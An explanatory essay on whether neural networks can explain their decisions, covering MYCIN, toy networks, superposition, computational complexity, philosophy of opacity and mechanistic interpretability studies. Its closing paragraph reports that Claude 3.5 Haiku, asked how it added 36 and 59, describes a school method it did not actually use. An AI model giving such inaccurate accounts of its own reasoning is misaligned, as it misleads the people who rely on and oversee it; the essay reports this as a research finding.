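# Can a neural network explain its decisions in terms people understand?

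## What is being asked when a neural network is asked to explain a decision?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many adjustable numbers to turn an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a typed question, into an output. A training procedure sets these numbers by running the program on examples and correcting its errors. Neural networks sort images, score borrowers and write text, and people affected by the results often want to know why a network produced a particular output. Explainable AI is the general attempt to answer them, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the answer in the network's internal numbers.

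Whether a neural network can explain a decision depends largely on what counts as an explanation. It is easier to start with older programs that apply rules people wrote, because the record of what such a program did and the explanation of it seem to be the same.

### A program that prints its rules

Suppose a lender's program has a rule to refuse any applicant whose repayments on existing debts take more than 40 per cent of income and who has missed a payment in the past year. It refuses a woman who spends 60 per cent of her income on repayments and has missed one payment in that time. If she asks why, the program can print the rule and the two facts that triggered it.

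MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, worked this way with medical rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program printed a question about whether a patient had picked up an infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism. It listed three facts it already had (a negative gram stain, a rod shape, and the ability to live with or without air), and then the rule that if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, for one family of bacteria. A second WHY brought up the larger goal behind that one. HOW went in the other direction, back to the source of a fact. When the doctor used it to check the gram stain, the program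 printed "You said so" and the number of the question he had answered.

The design made such answers easy to produce. Every rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule without a separate description of it. As a consultation ran, MYCIN also built a "history tree". Each node stood for a goal and listed the rules tried for it, whether they succeeded and, if not, why they failed. The program moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. It could also use the tree to explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by listing what had blocked the rules that would have produced it.

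Scott and colleagues wrote that printing the rules is enough if their content adequately shows why the program acted. Often it does not. William Clancey, who co-wrote the chapter, later worked on a teaching program that used MYCIN's rules, and his *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traces the problem to what the rules leave out. A rule that links a finding to a diagnosis compresses a model of the disease. Defending the rule requires that model, which MYCIN did not contain. The lender's rule likewise gives the figure of 40 per cent without a reason for choosing 40. Clancey recalled that he had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

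Even MYCIN, the most favorable case for machine explanation, relied on doctors to supply the medical reasoning behind its rules, though its steps were already sentences.

### A program that learned from past cases

Now give the same application to a neural network. It consists of units (also called neurons), each of which produces a number, and of weighted connections between them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a layman's guide, describes the usual arrangement: input units take in data from the world, units in one or more hidden layers transform it, and output units deliver the result. A weight is a number, set by training, that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. The number that a unit produces for a given input is its activation. In a common design the unit multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the products together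 with a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A toy version of the lender's network shows the whole process. Let the inputs run from 0 to 1, and let the woman's application read 0.5 for income, 0.6 for the share of income that goes on debt and 0.5 for missed payments. The network has two hidden units, A and B, and one output, which approves the loan if it comes out above zero. (The weights here are invented.)

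- Unit A: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10, which becomes 0
- Unit B: −0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.74
- Output: 1.2 × 0 − 1.5 × 0.74 + 0.6 = −0.51, so the lender refuses

The weights come from training, which starts with random values and runs the network on an old application whose outcome the lender knows. Training then measures the error in the output, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. If an earlier applicant with the same figures had repaid, training might move the weight of −1.5 to −1.4, which would raise the output from −0.51 to about −0.44. After many thousands of these adjustments, the network separates good risks from bad ones fairly well, though no person has chosen any of its weights.

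Those three lines contain no rule about debt. The debt figure enters both hidden units, with different weights and opposite signs, and mixes there with the other two inputs before anything reaches the output. Associative processing means computing this way, by combining many weighted connections at once without applying stated rules. A person can still follow the computation here, with eight weights and a constant, but large networks have billions of weights or more.

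Language models, the networks behind chatbots, generate text in a loop. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into lists of numbers. These pass through the layers, which produce a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again. Although the text appears one token at a time, the network can already contain information that bears on later words. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports an example that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found in their model Claude as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active in the network at the line break, before it had produced a word of the second line.

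When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN looked up the answer in its history tree. But when somebody asks a language model why it produced an answer, the model generates more tokens by the same procedure as before, and nothing in that procedure requires it to consult a record of the earlier computation.

### Where a concept sits in a network

If each unit stood for one thing that people have a word for, a list of activations such as "heavy debt, 0.9; steady job, 0.2" would be nearly as readable as MYCIN's rules. Early researchers hoped for something like this. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates what they found instead with three units, where 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Each concept is spread over several units, an arrangement called distributed representation, and each unit takes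 part in several concepts. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a unit in an image network that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Training produces this partly because it corrects only the output. Two arrangements of the inner numbers that give equally good outputs count as equally good, however readable they are. The network also has limited room. If each of its 1,000 units stood for one concept, it could hold at most 1,000 concepts, and the world contains more than that. Far more concepts fit if they correspond to combinations of activations, an arrangement called superposition, but they can then interfere with each other. In Astral Codex Ten's example, two units carry five concepts, and if "dog" and "heart" appear together, their activations may add up to the pattern for "apple". When most concepts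 are absent from most inputs, such collisions are rare, and the added capacity outweighs the interference.

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, which decomposed the activity of a 512-unit layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Each feature was a pattern of activation that seemed to stand for one property, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. Most of these properties could not be seen by looking at any single unit. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were units rated the features far easier to interpret.

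In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped build the case for superposition, turned against it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others had misread the classic examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. He also describes units in language models that grew by association from one case to a related one. For example, a unit for the letters "iy" came to fire for "diy" and then for "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job (a unit can push in a positive or negative direction, and each seems to count as a pole). Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

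Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its 90 per cent figure depends heavily on how broadly one defines a "main job". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines it too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Some commentators compare the figure with the 1.7 per cent of units that Cammarata's team had managed to interpret in 2023. That number came from a much older model, GPT-2 XL, and the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, rightly objected that the comparison is not like for like. The new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 units.

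*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives better evidence on the narrow point by measuring what a unit contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. It also tests its interpretations by switching units off. One unit in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases pushes the model towards the token "John". Shone and Dunlap found a unit contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

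The other half of the older picture has held up better. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact does spread across them, though the units involved mostly stood for related things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects the packing to occur, but in the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to rather than in the units. Every decision in a network involves a combination of units, which raises a further worry that Nanda describes in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A unit for pointed objects may do something quite different in combination with a unit for socks, and nobody can guarantee that a reading of the individual units has caught it.

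### Disclosure, explanation, reason, reasoning

People often say that a self-learning system could in principle report every step that led to a decision. They add that the report may make no sense to people, because a neural network works by association across many small numbers, and that reporting steps is different from reasoning. This claim combines three questions: whether the steps can be disclosed, whether people can understand them, and whether they amount to reasoning. A yes to one does not settle the others, as the loan application shows.

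Disclosure is a true record of the steps that produced an output, whether or not anyone can follow it. The three lines of arithmetic above are a complete disclosure of the toy network's refusal. An explanation lets a particular person understand why the network produced the output. The applicant might understand the refusal if she were told that her debts counted most against her, and that the network would have approved the loan if her repayments had been a fifth of her income and everything else had stayed the same (the output would have risen to 0.15). A statistician might want a different explanation.

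A reason for a decision counts in favour of it, which a mere cause need not do. Heavy debt is a reason to refuse a loan because it leaves less money for repayment. If the network refused the loan because past defaulters happened to use the same typeface on their forms, the typeface would be a cause of the refusal but not a reason for it. Stanford Rewired's *Here’s How to Build Trust in Algorithms* reports a demand for reasons from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who holds that a good explanation must also justify the criteria behind a decision.

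Finally, reasoning is reaching a conclusion because the considerations one relies on support it. A loan officer has reasoned if they refuse the woman because of her debts and would reconsider on learning that the debts belonged to someone else with the same name. An officer who refuses her out of dislike and cites the debts afterwards has not reasoned, even though the letter she receives may be identical.

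Much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are "explainable" arises because people expect different things from an explanation, as Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*. An explanation may come from the process that made the decision, or from an observer who inferred it from the inputs and outputs. It may only name the inputs that mattered ("debt and missed payments"), or also describe how they mattered. It may cover only the finished network, or also the training data that shaped it. It may account for one loan refusal, or teach the applicant how the system treats borrowers in general. Someone who asks only which inputs mattered can fairly call neural networks explainable, while someone who wants a meaningful account of the actual process may deny it, even if the two agree on every fact about the network. Sheh and Monteath concede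 that printing all the weights and activations would technically meet the stricter demand, but for any serious problem the printout would be neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

The same confusion appears in public argument about AI as a "black box". In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) maintains that "we know how LLMs work" (LLMs are large language models). They associate words in a vast space of numbers, though how they drew particular correlations from their training data remains obscure. TIME reports that even the engineers who make these systems do not really know how they write a poem or a recipe. The two claims are compatible because Salvaggio is describing how this type of machine works, which is known, while the engineers cannot explain how one trained network gets from a given prompt to a given line.

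## Why is a complete record of the steps not yet an explanation?

Anyone with a neural network's weights and input can record every step leading to its output, because the steps are ordinary arithmetic. But it is hard to learn from that record why the network produced the output, even when the network has only two hidden units.

### A network for a staircase light

A staircase light with a switch at each end is on when exactly one of the two switches is up. Write x₁ and x₂ for the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. The following network computes whether the light is on:

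h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows everything the network does with these four inputs. The output is 1 when exactly one switch is up, but neither hidden unit represents "exactly one". Unit h₁ counts the raised switches, unit h₂ is above zero only when both are up, and the output is h₁ minus twice h₂. A reader finds the rule by comparing the rows. Someone who saw only the last row would have a true record of one run (h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, output = 0) but could not tell from it that lowering either switch would turn the light on. To find that out, they would have to run the network on an input that isn't in their record.

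Other steps would give the same outputs on the four inputs. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and add the two. This network also gives 1 for exactly one raised switch, but its record for two raised switches is 0, 0, 0. If both switches are set halfway, at 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. "Exactly one" therefore describes what the networks have in common on four inputs, but not how each computes its output or what each does with other inputs. MYCIN's record was easier to use because it contained the rules.

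### Seven billion multiplications

A fairly small language model has 7 billion weights. To produce one token, it does about one multiplication per weight, plus some further work that grows with the length of the text. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 222 years to do those 7 billion multiplications, and more than 66,000 years for an answer of 300 tokens. At 50 products to a page, the record for one token would fill 280,000 volumes of 500 pages each.

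Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that everything a network computes on its way to an output "could, in theory, be printed out", which nobody can do for a human being. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She now diagnoses sleep apnea in a man with bushy eyebrows. Nobody can print what went on in her head, and her own report may be no help, since she may not know that she has made the association. A network is more open to inspection than Mary is, but a printout of its steps that fills 280,000 volumes is of little use to a loan applicant.

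### Turning the arithmetic into yes-or-no questions

Perhaps the record only needs a better layout to become an explanation. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite a network as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, without changing its outputs.

The method works because a max(0, …) unit has only two modes. It is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its sum along unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network computes a single weighted sum of the inputs. The staircase network becomes a decision tree that first checks whether x₁ + x₂ is above 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, the tree checks whether x₁ + x₂ is above 1. If not, the output is x₁ + x₂, and if so, it is 2 − (x₁ + x₂). This tree agrees with the network on every possible input, including switches at the halfway point. Two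 units have four on-off patterns, but h₂ cannot be on while h₁ is off, so the tree has only three branches.

In a deeper network, the answers for one layer determine the weights that effectively apply to the input in the next layer, and so determine the next questions. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for all networks in which data flows one way through units of this kind. Aytekin claims the result holds for any type of unit. But for units whose response curves smoothly, which many language models use, the tree needs infinitely many branches even for a single unit, and he concedes that this "might not be a useful result".

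For a small network the tree is a real help. Take the lender's toy network, which refused the woman with heavy debts. On her application unit A was off and unit B was on, and with that pattern the whole network reduces to

score = 0.6 + 0.45 × income − 1.35 × debt share − 1.05 × missed payments

which gives the same −0.51 as before. She can see from this that debt weighed three times as heavily as income, and in the other direction. The formula has a limited range, though. If her repayments fell to a fifth of her income, unit A would switch on and a different formula would take over. The old one would predict a score of 0.03, while the network's actual score would be 0.15.

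Aytekin got a similar benefit from the tree of a network with four hidden units, trained to reproduce the curve y = x². The tree had 16 branches, but many were impossible because they required a number to be, say, both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Only five remained after he removed those. From these he could read off two flaws that would have been hard to see from the weights alone: the network's curve was lopsided, although the true curve is symmetrical, and it would drift away from it at large positive and negative values.

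The number of possible patterns doubles with each unit, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer mean at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion, before impossible ones are pruned. Explaining one decision takes only one path through the tree, but that path is the original record in a different layout. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, it consists of up to 10,000 tests of whether a weighted sum of all the inputs is above zero. If the input is a photograph, each sum can include every pixel.

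### The cost of answering a simple "why"

People may not have to read the steps if a computer can search them and return a short answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard that search is. They imagine a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers. A rejected author might learn that the machine turned the paper down because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Computer scientists call such a set of facts a sufficient reason, because it guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. Or the author might learn the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The journal might also report what proportion of papers the machine accepts among those that share certain facts with this one.

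A computer could answer any of these questions by trying every combination of the facts. With 30 yes-or-no facts there are about a billion combinations, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. So Barceló and colleagues asked whether a faster method exists. They compared networks with a class of diagrams slightly broader than decision trees, and with linear models, which have no hidden units and just add up weighted inputs.

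| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts suffice for the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer facts suffice? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

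Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which computers can usually handle. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that avoids explosive growth in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, in which it is easy to check a counterexample but hard to establish that there isn't one. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a claim that a given set of facts is sufficient could be hard. Experts think the last class, #P, which covers counting problems, is harder still.

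Networks are worst or joint worst on every row. Even for trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues also found, with a finer measure of difficulty, that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. Aytekin's translation does not avoid these results, because finding the smallest change in a tree is quick only relative to the size of the tree, which may be exponentially larger than the network.

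Still, these results concern worst cases and exact answers. A particular trained network may be much easier to search than the worst one imaginable, and a refused borrower can use a small change even if nobody has proved that it is the smallest. The definitions also cover every combination of facts, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, and *Hard to Explain* (2024) examines the same sort of query for realistic inputs. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how interpretable a model is. It can't be the only measure, because a sufficient reason that a computer finds in a second might still contain 400 facts.

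### Must a simpler account be wrong somewhere?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers a proof that simplicity always has a price. He treats a model as a function f, that is, a complete pairing of inputs with outputs. An explanation is another function, g, which approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that computes the function. His central theorem is:

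if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To prove the claim, suppose that g matched f on every input. The short program for g would then also compute f, which contradicts the assumption that f has no program that short.

This is sound, but limited in three ways. First, Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest possible program, and a network with a great many weights may compute something with a very short one. Someone could train a network with a million weights to work the staircase light, and "exactly one switch is up" would describe its behaviour on all four inputs without error. The theorem does not establish whether a given large network has such a short, exact description, and no general method can, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Second, the guaranteed error may be a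 single one, on an input that nobody will ever enter. Third, the theorem applies only to accounts of a model's entire behaviour. Rao himself argues that an account of a limited range of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate, as the formula for the woman's loan was.

His stronger claims are less secure. He maintains that for functions whose yes-or-no outputs follow no pattern, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That can't be right as stated, because a program could store the correct answers for 60 per cent of the inputs and answer "no" to the rest. It would be about 60 per cent as long as the full list and wrong on only about 20 per cent of inputs. He also argues that the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of input variables. But his proof, which divides the range of inputs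 into a grid of small boxes and lists one output for each, sets only an upper limit on the length an explanation could need. Some functions with many variables need far less, such as the average of a thousand numbers, which can be explained in one line.

Shortening the description of a network makes it less accurate, by an amount that depends on the network. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* in one page and then in half a page. He mentions techniques that can often remove 19 of every 20 weights from a network with only a small loss of performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000 left, which is far too many to read. People who extract approximate rules from networks accept larger errors to get a much shorter description.

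### Smolensky against Fodor and Pylyshyn

In Rao's theorem, error depends on length. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a different reason why rules in familiar terms might not fit a network exactly. His *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* is about the human mind, which connectionists model as a network of simple units, but the argument also applies to artificial networks.

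In a program like MYCIN, each symbol stands for something people have a concept of, such as a gram stain. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and a single unit stands for something finer, for which there may be no word. Only the laws for units and weights describe the network exactly. Rules stated in concepts describe it in less detail, and they hold approximately and under favourable conditions. Smolensky compared this to physics, where Newton's laws work very well for billiard balls although the exact laws are those of quantum mechanics.

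He illustrated this with a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current if a resistance goes up. If the question was well posed and the network had unlimited time to settle, its answers conformed to the laws of circuits. An observer could have credited it with knowing Ohm's law, although no unit or connection contained that law. If the question was muddled or the network had too little time, it satisfied as many of its constraints as it could, and strict application of the law would not have predicted the result. The staircase network is a smaller example. "Exactly one" describes it perfectly as long as the switches are fully up or down, but one has to go back to the sums to predict what it does with a switch at 0.5.

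If Smolensky is right, an account in ordinary concepts can be useful and mostly accurate, but it will have exceptions that can be explained only in terms of the units. Better research would reduce these exceptions but not eliminate them.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also from 1988, argued that the real laws of thought are about symbols. Their main evidence was that thinking is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. Associations between units don't guarantee it, because a network can be wired to handle the first thought but not the second. Connectionists can design a network that handles both by having it build and manipulate structured symbols. But then, Fodor and Pylyshyn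 replied, the network is merely the machinery on which a symbolic system runs. Its weights would matter to psychology about as much as the voltages in a computer chip matter to someone who wants to know how a program calculates tax.

Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that if a network reasons, its reasoning can be described in terms of symbols and rules, and the 280,000-volume printout is a record of the hardware. Smolensky holds that the printout contains the exact account and the rules only approximate it. He answered the charge about systematicity by describing ways to combine patterns of activation so that the whole pattern has identifiable parts, such as "John" in the role of lover. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that those parts exist only in the mathematician's analysis. They argued that a part stored in a computer's memory is physically present and can have effects, whereas in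 Smolensky's networks only the activations of the units can.

A network can implement a rule exactly over a given range, as the staircase network does, or only approximate it. A network that passes every behavioural test of systematicity might be doing either, so arguments about networks in general can't settle the dispute. Someone has to look inside the particular network, as researchers do when they try to translate activations into features.

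### What makes a process opaque

Philosophers call a person's inability to follow a process opacity, and disclosing the steps reduces it more under some of their definitions than under others. The idea comes from Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes a 2009 definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything that bears on what one may conclude from it. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the process, so the lender's program may be opaque to the applicant but clear to the programmer.

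In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek tied the definition of opacity to justification. They call a process opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey all of the steps of the justification". Taken literally, the "and" means that both conditions must hold, so a lender could end the opacity by giving the applicant access to the printout. Presumably they mean that either condition is enough. The process is then still opaque to the applicant, because she can't survey 280,000 volumes.

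Müller's classification of opacity shows where disclosure helps. In shallow opacity, a bank could find out why its system refused someone but does not tell her. Disclosure, or at least some candour, would fix that. In standard opacity, the bank's experts do not know the reason either, and in deep opacity they could not find it even with their best efforts. Publishing the system's weights removes only the bank's secrecy.

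The emphasis on justification is also compatible with computational reliabilism. Durán, who defends this view, holds that people can be justified in relying on a process whose steps they cannot follow, as long as it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply the view to astronomy. They think astronomers may use opaque machine-learning methods to reconstruct images of black holes if other methods supply independent checks, and they see little need in such cases to make the methods explainable. This is persuasive for astronomers, who want to know whether the image is right. But the refused borrower wants to know which of her circumstances made her a poor risk, and she cannot learn that from the lender's excellent record, even if it gives her grounds to believe the lender's assessment.

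### Whether association or size is to blame

Søgaard asks which property of networks makes them opaque. His question bears on the common claim that a network's steps make no sense to people because it works by association across many small numbers. He separates the question of why a trained network gives a certain output for a certain input (inference-opacity) from that of how its training data produced its weights (training-opacity). He then lists five possible causes of opacity: networks are big, they work with continuous quantities, they are nonlinear (doubling an input need not double its effect), their inner units have no predefined meaning, and they learn in increments, from small batches of data in some order.

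Søgaard tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that everyone finds easy to understand and seeing whether the model becomes hard to understand. A short flowchart that asks how tall someone is uses a continuous quantity, and it is still clear. Income tax with a threshold is nonlinear, and people still understand it. Units without a predefined meaning are comparable to compound quantities like mass, which can be treated as shorthand for volume times density. To test size, he considers a simple classifier that judges film reviews by adding up the evidence from each word. A person can follow the verdict when eight favourable words outweigh four unfavourable ones, but nobody can when a review contains thousands of telling words, even though the method is just as simple and each word still counts independently. He concludes that size is enough to make a model's outputs opaque and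 that the other four properties are not. He also proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is opaque in this way.

Both toy networks fit the hypothesis, since a patient reader can follow them completely. If Søgaard is right, the important word in the common claim is "many". In his view, association doesn't make a network of two units hard to understand, and replacing a large network with an equally large set of crisp rules wouldn't make it easier to understand. He uses Aytekin's result against the philosopher John Zerilli, who holds that networks are unintelligible in a way that simpler models are not. If networks can be translated into decision trees, and nobody objects to trees in principle, then only size can be the problem.

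An enormous model can still make individual decisions that are easy to follow. A well-balanced decision tree with a million endings reaches any of them in about 20 questions, and if each question is about one familiar fact, the path makes a good explanation. A decision is hard to follow when many parts of the model affect it. In the usual kind of network, nearly all the parts affect each decision because processing is associative, so a large network has no short path to print.

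Søgaard attributes training-opacity to learning in increments. Two networks that start out identical and see the same examples in a different order can end up with different weights, so no one can account for the weights without the full history. He thinks a saved history would make the process accessible. Stein and Raidl (2026) are more pessimistic in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A network's designers have a complete record of its training but still struggle to explain events in it, such as "grokking", in which a network that has long since memorised its examples suddenly begins to handle new ones. Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to features that training shares with complex natural systems, including feedback and sensitivity to the starting values. Removing those features would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be permanent.

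### Whether the record already counts as an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks can be explained. One of their examples is a network that sorts mammograms into four classes by breast tissue density. They explain why it put an image in a class by listing the numbers that encode the image, the network's layout and all its weights, along with the rule that an image goes to the class with the highest probability. The classification can be deduced from this information. This satisfies Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's standard philosophical model, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts. They argue that networks can also be explained under three later models, based respectively on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

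They add that a more complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. Suppose a steel ball moves across a table because somebody has brought a magnet close to it. A physicist could replace the simple law that magnets attract such metals with detailed laws of force and friction. The new explanation would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement could still be deduced from it. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people understand better.

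Much of the disagreement here is over the word "explanation". Erasmus and colleagues use it for a disclosure together with the general rules, and they use "understandable explanation" for what most people mean by an explanation. Some philosophers insist on the ordinary usage, in which an explanation must suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and that learning often begins that way. Their usage makes clear that the facts about the network are all available and that the difficulty is in making them intelligible.

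A more substantial objection is that the deduction doesn't distinguish what affected the outcome from what didn't. On the woman's application, the weight of 1.2 from unit A was multiplied by zero and made no difference to the refusal, yet the deduction presents it in the same way as the weight that led to the refusal. The philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed if the conditions had been different. Erasmus and colleagues regard this as a mark of a deeper or more satisfying explanation, but not as a requirement for an explanation. The printout meets Woodward's demand in principle, because the weights also determine the output for every other input, but someone still has to work out from them how the outcome would change.

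## Can researchers translate the steps into terms people follow?

Addition is a good test of whether researchers can explain a network's calculations in terms people understand. They can run a network on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, check all 10,000 answers, and compare the network's internal steps with methods they already know, such as adding in columns and carrying the 1.

### Adding around a circle

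Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a very small network that did clock arithmetic. On a clock, five hours after 9 is 2, because the count starts again at 12. Their network used 113 numbers instead of 12. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with one layer, 512 hidden units and a little over 200,000 weights. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually added nearly all the other pairs correctly too.

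Training had turned each number into a position on a circle. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as combining rotations: turn the hand by the first number, then by the second. A cosine and a sine fix a position on a circle, and two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

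Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle between one number and the next. On a 12-hour clock w is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150 degrees (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5), so for 9 + 5 the identities give:

- Cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- Sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The position with that cosine and sine is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

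The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. On the 12-hour clock, the answers 1 and 3 would score 0.87 and the answer 8 would score −1. With 113 numbers around a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. But the network adds up scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers sit 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer one above it scores about −2.

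This explanation could still be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by altering the network. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with values from a formula in sines and cosines, and the network was as accurate as before. It did clearly worse when they removed any one of the five circles and better when they removed everything except the five circles, which suggests that the rest was noise.

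Their analysis also explains grokking, the late jump in performance that Stein and Raidl cited as hard to explain, at least for this one small network and its one task. For about the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the circles, but its results on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, when the training method, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers.

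Nanda and colleagues admit that the work took "significant amounts of manual effort". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the method they found as elegant but specific to modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in another kind of network, an image generator that had learned modular addition with images in place of numbers. But there is no reason to expect circles in a lender's network, because an applicant's debts do not return to zero when they reach a certain amount.

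### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text. Anthropic writes in a summary of its research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that the model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated the strategies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "36+59=".

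The researchers found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got 95, Haiku describes a different method, the one people learn at school.

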